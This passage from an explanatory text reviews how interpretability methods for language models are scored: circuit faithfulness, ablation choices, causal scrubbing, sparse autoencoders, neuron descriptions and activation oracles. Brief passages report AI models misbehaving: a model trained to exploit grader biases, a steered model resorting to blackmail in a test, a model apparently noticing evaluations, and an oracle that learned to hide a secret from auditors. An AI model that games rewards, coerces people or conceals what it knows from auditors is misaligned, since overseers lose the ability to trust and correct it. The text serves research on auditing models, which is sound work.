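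A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that roughly carry it out. They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, where there is no right answer, and looked for changes in the logit difference. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 into seven classes:

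| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name to the output |
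| Negative name mover heads | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(S)$ be a model's average performance when researchers ablate everything outside a set of parts $S$. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty set, so $F(\varnothing)$ is the performance left after they ablate everything. Two ratios then express how far the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and how far it is necessary:

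$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit ablated. The sufficiency ratio is also called normalised faithfulness, and most published scores are some version of it. Wang and colleagues in effect set $F(\varnothing)$ to zero, which is reasonable if a model without its heads favours neither name. Their circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so it was 87% faithful.

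They ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages over the sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is the right one but keeps what all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. They ablated only attention heads and left the layers of neurons intact. GPT-2 small can't do the task if all of those layers after the first are ablated, so the 26 heads' 87% faithfulness depends heavily on them.

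A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one scores 100% for sufficiency and 0% for necessity, and a researcher who finds one may never look for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts, so this gap should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit:

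$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

There are too many subsets of 26 heads to try them all. When Wang and colleagues chose subsets at random, or removed one class of heads at a time, the gaps were small. But when they built subsets head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole behaviour. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Something in GPT-2 small outside the circuit was still doing the task without the removed heads.

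The minimality test looks for heads that don't belong. For each head $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the other heads for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Every head passed, though the bar was low, since some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is better, even though it leaves out known parts of the mechanism. Tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was less complete than the full circuit.

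Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a weakness in GPT-2 small. If the model uses repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

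### Why one circuit can have several scores

In an invented network, the logit difference on every prompt is

$$y = 4 - (b - 2)^2$$

where the 4 comes from the circuit and $b$ is the activation of a part outside it. On half the prompts $b$ is 1 and on the other half it is 3, so $y$ is always 3. A researcher who wants to score the circuit has to replace $b$ with something:

| Replacement for $b$ | Value of $b$ | $y$ | Faithfulness, $F(C)/F(M)$ |
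|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean over all prompts | 2 | 4 | 133% |
| Resampling (value from a random prompt) | 1 or 3 | 3 | 100% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation shows that the network needs $b$, and resampling shows that it doesn't matter which of its two usual values $b$ takes. Mean ablation sets $b$ to 2, a value it never has on a real prompt, and this happens to remove a penalty that always applies in the whole network. The circuit therefore scores above 100%, which is as much a failure to match the network as a score of 67%. Something similar can happen in GPT-2 small if a researcher leaves the negative name movers out of the circuit, because nothing then lowers the right name's score.

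The AI safety group Redwood Research argues for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers who say that a part doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour, not that the network would work without it. Resampling tests this directly because it keeps the part's activations in their usual range but breaks their connection with the current prompt.

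Ablation values are only one of the choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, and whether to do so at every word or only at certain positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. Then they varied the choices for the IOI circuit:

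- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With connections at specific word positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues actually claimed, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Sentences that mention the names in the order "Mary, John, Mary" had different scores from those in the order "John, Mary, Mary", with everything else held fixed.
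- Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other.

A circuit's score can depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the averages are equal and the circuit scores 100%. Scored separately, the prompts give 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can produce enormous percentages, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even without those, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The circuit matches GPT-2 small on average partly because its overshoots and undershoots cancel out, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

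These choices also affect which circuit looks correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny networks that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so their workings were known. In one network, a connection carries only the positions of the characters in the input, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. In an earlier comparison, three automated search methods were marked down for failing to recover the true circuits of two such networks. But the answer key was based on zero ablation, while the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did. With a key based on resampling, all three then recovered the circuits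 perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they only want to know how it selects the name. A score means almost nothing unless the ablation method is reported with it.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests a list of parts but not an explanation of what each part does. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test both. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each step to a part of the network, and then makes every replacement that should preserve the behaviour if the match is right.

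Suppose a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C supposedly don't matter. The test runs as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that supposedly matters, draw another input for which the algorithm's step has the same result. For part A, (8, 0, 4) will do, since 5 and 8 are both above 3.
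3. Work back through whatever feeds into that part in the same way. Part A supposedly uses only the first number, so its other two inputs can come from anywhere in the dataset.
4. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, such as part C, use its activation on a random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, and repeat for many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. In a longer account, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, measure the change in terms of loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

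$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. This score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. It tested one claim about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and two about how those heads get it. The first claim recovered 88% of the loss when combined with one of the others, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, recovered only 35%. Adding pathways to the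 account over several rounds raised this to 86%.

A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so tends to score lower. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger objects that a developer could submit the least specific hypothesis, that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. This would get a perfect score without explaining anything, because it permits no replacements that could degrade the model's performance. Hubinger argued that causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation is sufficient but not whether all of it is necessary. The faithfulness ratio has the same limitation, since it is always 100% when $C = M$.

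A reply in the comments described two remedies that Redwood had been trying. The first was to penalise explanations for their size, measured by how many dimensions of the activations passed between layers they say the model uses. The second was to have an adversary add back parts that the explanation dismissed as unimportant. If the scrubbed model's predictions then change a good deal, those parts did matter. The penalty deals with the trivial explanation, which includes the whole model and so has the largest possible size. But even with both remedies, someone still has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller explanation. The commenter didn't claim that the remedies met every concern.

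The adversary helps with a different problem, which is that a wrong explanation can pass because its errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes cases in which the scrubbed model does better than the original on some inputs and worse on others, so a wrong hypothesis recovers the full loss on average. An adversary could expose this by restoring only the parts that hid the errors. But no adversary can help if two properties always occur together in the data. For example, if every tidy prompt is a test, causal scrubbing will accept a tidiness detector as a test detector. Hubinger also pointed out that the method averages over a chosen dataset, so even a perfect score does not provide the worst-case guarantee he wanted.

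One of the creators of causal scrubbing later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret its scores. They couldn't say whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. According to a review on the same page, the method's poor results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that explanations of some toy models had done quite well when tested with the method.

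### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Even if nobody knows what a score of 87% means, scores might still be useful for choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of including more of the model. Other researchers had already published circuits in trained language models for four of the 14 tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known circuits.

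They gave each circuit a faithfulness score $F$ and a behavioural score $Q$. $F$ was the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the whole model's on 100 prompts, so a higher $F$ meant the probabilities were closer. $Q$ was the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the whole model's answers, even when those were wrong. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of answers with a later year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher $F$ had the lower $Q$.

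First they made circuits by hand, replacing anywhere from one connection to 75% of a known circuit with connections outside it. (For one task they swapped whole heads.) When they ranked pairs of these circuits by faithfulness, using resampling, they misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. On Greater-Than, the figure rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is about as bad as random guessing. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on $Q$. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it: they misranked 3.9% of pairs with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

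Then they took circuits from four automated search methods, compared each method's circuits with one another, and got these results on the language-model tasks:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Misranked, resampling (%) | Misranked, mean (%) | Misranked, zero (%) | Average loss of $Q$, resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.8 |
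| EAP-IG | Does the same with a more careful kind of gradient | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC | Ablates connections in turn and drops the unimportant ones | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 2.0 |

Under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, but most of those mistakes involved small differences in $Q$. The last column gives the average difference within the misranked pairs, and one or two points amounts to one or two prompts in a hundred. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for a misranking, so some of these pairs may be practically tied. The differences were larger under zero ablation, averaging up to 11.8 points for Edge-SP. Misranking also occurred with other faithfulness metrics. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among these circuits, KL divergence, the logit difference and a similar measure based on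 probabilities all ranked the worse circuit higher.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit normally receives signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces them with signals that may not suit it. One circuit may perform better with the replacements than another without being closer to the model's real mechanism. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the whole model's own signals outside the circuits and computed $F$ again, trying up to 50 different sets of signals. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

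This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks first. The evidence that restoring them identifies the right circuit is weaker, because a close ranking has many chances to flip over 50 attempts, although the second set of prompts guards against flukes. Restored signals may also supply information that a circuit couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues treat restoration as a way to diagnose the problem rather than as a better score.

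$Q$ also depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. Geng and colleagues used resampling to find out what each circuit would answer on its own, so the "better" circuit in each pair is the one that does better under resampling. A score based on zero ablation was therefore always likely to disagree with $Q$ more. In the resampling column, $F$ and $Q$ come from the same kind of ablation, so any disagreement must come from the different prompts or from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. They showed that two reasonable measures of the same circuits often disagree, sometimes badly, but they had no independent way of telling which circuit was closer to the truth.

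### An illusion from patching a single direction

The engineer in the bank example might patch only the part of M's activations that lies along the probe's direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that this can produce an illusion, in which the patch changes the output through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a component in M has two activations. The first is 1 for test prompts and −1 for real ones, but no later layer reads it. The second would make M ask for confirmation if it rose, but it is 0 on every prompt. M doesn't use this component to tell tests from real requests. Now the engineer patches the direction halfway between the two activations, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a test prompt into a real one:

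$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0) \cdot v\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Here $(2, 0)$ is the difference between the test activations $(1, 0)$ and the real ones $(-1, 0)$. The patch turns a difference in the first activation into a change in the second, and M asks for confirmation. The engineer would naturally but wrongly conclude that M stores "this is a test" along $v$ and acts on it. Patching the whole component shows this, because it gives $(1, 0)$ and M's behaviour stays the same. Makelov and colleagues report that the illusion can also arise with several directions at once, including on the IOI task.

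In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some merit, since a direction that a network uses may well include a component that later layers ignore. But the arithmetic above holds whoever is right about the definition. A successful patch along one direction shows that the patch can change the output, but the engineer needs further tests to show that M normally produces the behaviour that way.

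### What a good circuit score supports

Suppose the engineer resamples every attention head in M except the chosen twelve, and the gap between test prompts and real ones shrinks from 18 percentage points to 16. If the engineer keeps twelve random heads instead, the gap shrinks to one point. On these prompts, with M's neurons running normally and all the other heads resampled, the chosen twelve therefore preserve 89% of the gap. This supports the claim that these parts are sufficient, which a probe could not do.

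Every qualification in that sentence is needed. The engineer should also report the scores under zero and mean ablation, because a score that falls from 89% to 30% under a different ablation depends as much on the method as on M. If some prompts score 300% and others −100%, the average doesn't show that the circuit describes M poorly on most of them.

To claim that the twelve heads fully account for the behaviour, the engineer would have to ablate them and find that the gap disappears, then search for subsets of heads that break the match between circuit and model. Wang and colleagues ran this search on their own circuit and found such subsets. To explain how the heads work, the engineer would also need to state what each one computes and test that claim, perhaps by causal scrubbing. These scores cover only prompts in the dataset. A guarantee for every input would require something closer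 to a mathematical proof from M's weights.

The engineer could also use the circuit to predict which real payment requests M will misclassify as tests, and then run M on those requests. Choosing a convenient ablation wouldn't make the predictions correct.

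## Scores for features and for written descriptions of them

The engineer can learn from a circuit which of M's attention heads matter, but not what the activations passing between them mean. To find out, developers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations and have a language model write a short description of each feature the SAE learns. One set of scores measures how well the features reproduce the activations, and another measures how well the descriptions predict when a feature is active.

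### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns a layer's activations $a$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, then turns that list back into an approximation, $\hat{a}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

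The SAE learns the numbers in $W$ and $b$ during training, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in activation space, so $\hat{a}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training tries to reduce

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation and the second penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Gao and colleagues preferred a simpler method, in which they kept the $k$ strongest features, set the rest to zero, and trained on the first term alone.

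Researchers usually report three scores. Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of features active at once. Unexplained variance compares the SAE's errors with those from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

For the third score, researchers put $\hat{a}$ in place of the layer's real activations, run the rest of the network, and measure its loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$. They compare this with the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{model}}$, and with the loss after they replace the activations with zeros, $L_{\text{zero}}$:

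$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

A dictionary can do well on all three scores and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own entry. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time but reveal no structure. The size of a dictionary doesn't mean much by itself either. An earlier SAE had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive, meaning they became active at least once in ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

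### What a score of 98% leaves out

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text, which means that it typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 14%. With an SAE's approximation at one layer, the loss rises to 2.2 (11%). With zeros there instead, it rises to 12.0, or about one chance in 160,000. The SAE recovers

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 98\%$$

of the loss. Suppose also that, for models like this one, ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.2. With the SAE in place, the model then predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

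| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 99% | 32% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96% | 1% |

The percentages look good because substituting zeros raises the loss so much. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 4.0, where the correct word gets a probability of about 2%, would score 80%.

The invented numbers are close to a real result. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They argue that the compute figure is more natural to report. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

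The compute figure is still an average over ordinary text. If M's signal for "this is a test" matters on only one prompt in ten thousand, an SAE could miss it completely with almost no effect on any of these scores.

### Scoring the descriptions

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for the single neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then had to predict the neuron's activation on each word of some passages from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real ones $r$:

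$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(s, r)}{\sigma_s\, \sigma_r}$$

A score of 1 means that a neuron's actual activations and those predicted from its description rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Of some 300,000 neurons, about 1,700 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than humans did.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of those high-scoring descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They had another model list words that fitted each description, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. The neurons were active on 64% of the words their descriptions covered (precision). The "days of the week" neuron, for example,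 was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores did no better in the retest.

The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the five random ones will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

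Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses. If some neurons represent locations, copying their activations from a sentence about one country into a sentence about another should change which capital the model names. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen directly for being active on the right words changed it far more often, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions didn't identify them. Some descriptions were also too vague to test. More than 30% of all the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say which words would count against a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items".

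Developers now describe SAE features in much the same way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a larger model to find the pattern in passages where a feature is active. It also introduces a test that takes less compute, because the second model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. *Open source automated interpretability* marks the most active words in each passage instead of listing a number for every word.

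Precision is still the weak point because measuring it takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" gets a high score, although it is wrong most of the time. They expect this error to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce features whose descriptions score well.

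### Replacement models

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses features to approximate what the model's neurons compute. They substituted it for the neurons to get a replacement model whose parts people can interpret. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

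*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a successful case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

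In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That figure measures how often the researchers felt satisfied, so it has the same problems as other uses of the feeling of understanding as evidence. The replacement model was also a rough copy of the original. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for a small research model chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs include error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also take the model's attention as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

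Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first, and explains the original model only if the two work alike, which matching outputs can't establish. They accept that the objection applies only partly to the Dallas experiment. The features came from the transcoder, but the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". If the account of how that model works had been wrong, the change it predicted probably wouldn't have happened.

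Reading a graph also depends on the descriptions of its features, and a later test suggests that these descriptions are a poor guide to what the features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for green. When the researchers asked for the code instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

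The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, with one feature in each group that changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. The score is the average position of the right feature in Opus's ranking, where 0 is always first and random ordering would give 0.5:

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most strongly | 0.457 |
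| The same, plus the output words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The passages, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Descriptions are usually based on the passages, but choosing from the passages alone was hardly better than guessing. Connections to later features helped, though not enough to make the choice reliable. The test had only ten groups, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, but auditors face the same difficulty. Of several features that seemed to mean "desperation", only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

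### Whether the features are useful

An SAE with mediocre scores could still be useful for a practical task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by using SAEs to detect harmful requests, and published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Linear probes on the ordinary activations did better than probes restricted to SAE features, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then moved effort away from SAE research. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

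One reply from researchers who still use SAEs is that, unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples, so its user doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. On this view, an SAE is a sort of clustering algorithm that gives a useful first impression of a model or dataset, with odd omissions and badly drawn categories. Once there is a hypothesis to test, a supervised method will usually do better. This is a much more modest claim than the one that originally drew many people to SAEs, that they might produce a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents.

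Another reply concerns cases in which no labelled data can separate the wanted concept from the unwanted one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues took a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They found the features for gender and removed them, using only data in which gender always predicted profession. Simply deleting words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Sceptics also doubt that such cases will come up often, since anyone prepared to put that much work into interpretability could collect better data instead.

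SAEs have also disappointed as a tool for discovery, where they should have an advantage over probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Giving the agent an SAE did not reliably help it find the root cause of the model's odd habits. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected those habits. In earlier work an SAE had helped with this task, but only when its training data included the documents that had taught the model about the biases, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

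### Models that describe activations

Some researchers now skip the dictionary and train a language model to describe activations in words. LatentQA, a dataset published in 2024, pairs activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for example because a hidden instruction told the model how to behave. Activation oracles extend this approach. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as also learning from yes-or-no questions and from predicting the words before or after an activation. A user can give the oracle an activation and ask about it in plain English.

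This training works only where researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids that limit with two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser reads an activation $a$ and writes a short text $t$. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(t) \rVert^2$$

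where $R(t)$ is the reconstructor's output. The pair first learns from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Then the verbaliser receives a reward whenever its text leads to a good reconstruction, and a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style keeps the text readable. On three Claude models, NLAs explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

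The method has had some success. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another test, they edited an NLA's text so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched its rhyme to "mouse" about half the time.

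Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. "The one with the torn blue cover" may be enough for a librarian to find a book, but it gives no idea of the plot. They apply this argument to one of the NLA's most striking results. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA texts suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model's output never stated this. The signal weakened when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But a representation of "this prompt looks artificial", which would not amount to a belief about being tested, would have weakened too. The two are therefore hard to tell apart, as "test" and "tidy" were for M's engineer.

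### Reading the activation or guessing

A describer can also go wrong by working out roughly what the input text was and answering from that, without reporting anything the studied model has added. This is possible because an activation usually encodes much of the input text, and the describer is a language model with its own knowledge.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country has. They compared a describer trained on LatentQA with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the input text but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. On Ministral, the text-only copy averaged 68% and the describer 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text.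 On most questions, these answers were about as accurate as the describer's.

Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained only the studied model on them. The describer could get these facts right only by reading the activations, and it got none right. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the describer on the invented people. A faithful describer should have had nothing to report, but this one gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, because it was drawing on its own training. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and older describers, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) still treats the matter as contested.

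Later work offers some evidence that oracles do read activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a word such as "moon" secret while giving hints about it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the exact word in 94% of cases, averaged over several kinds of prompt. Some of the transcripts contained hints, but the oracle also did well on activations from text that revealed little about the word.

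Training an oracle on the secretive model itself made it worse at reading that model, contrary to what Bersia and Gaintseva expected. Its accuracy on that model's secret word fell to 35%, while oracles trained on models with other secrets were still 71% accurate. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, which had evidently learned not to mention it. An auditor who relied on that oracle would wrongly conclude that the model had no secret word.

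In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this guessing through training. They split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the activations. With this and other changes, their oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but it still made things up frequently. Asking it the same question ten times helped identify the more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time, while answers on which at least eight of the ten samples agreed were right 94.3% of the time, though only about a fifth of the questions produced that much agreement. Further training on narrow tasks never made the oracle better than a linear probe, and in many cases Bauer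 and colleagues could have learned as much by reading the chain of thought.

NLAs invent details too. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the NLA's texts for neighbouring words. They could check only claims about the input, because nobody has known correct answers for what the model was thinking.

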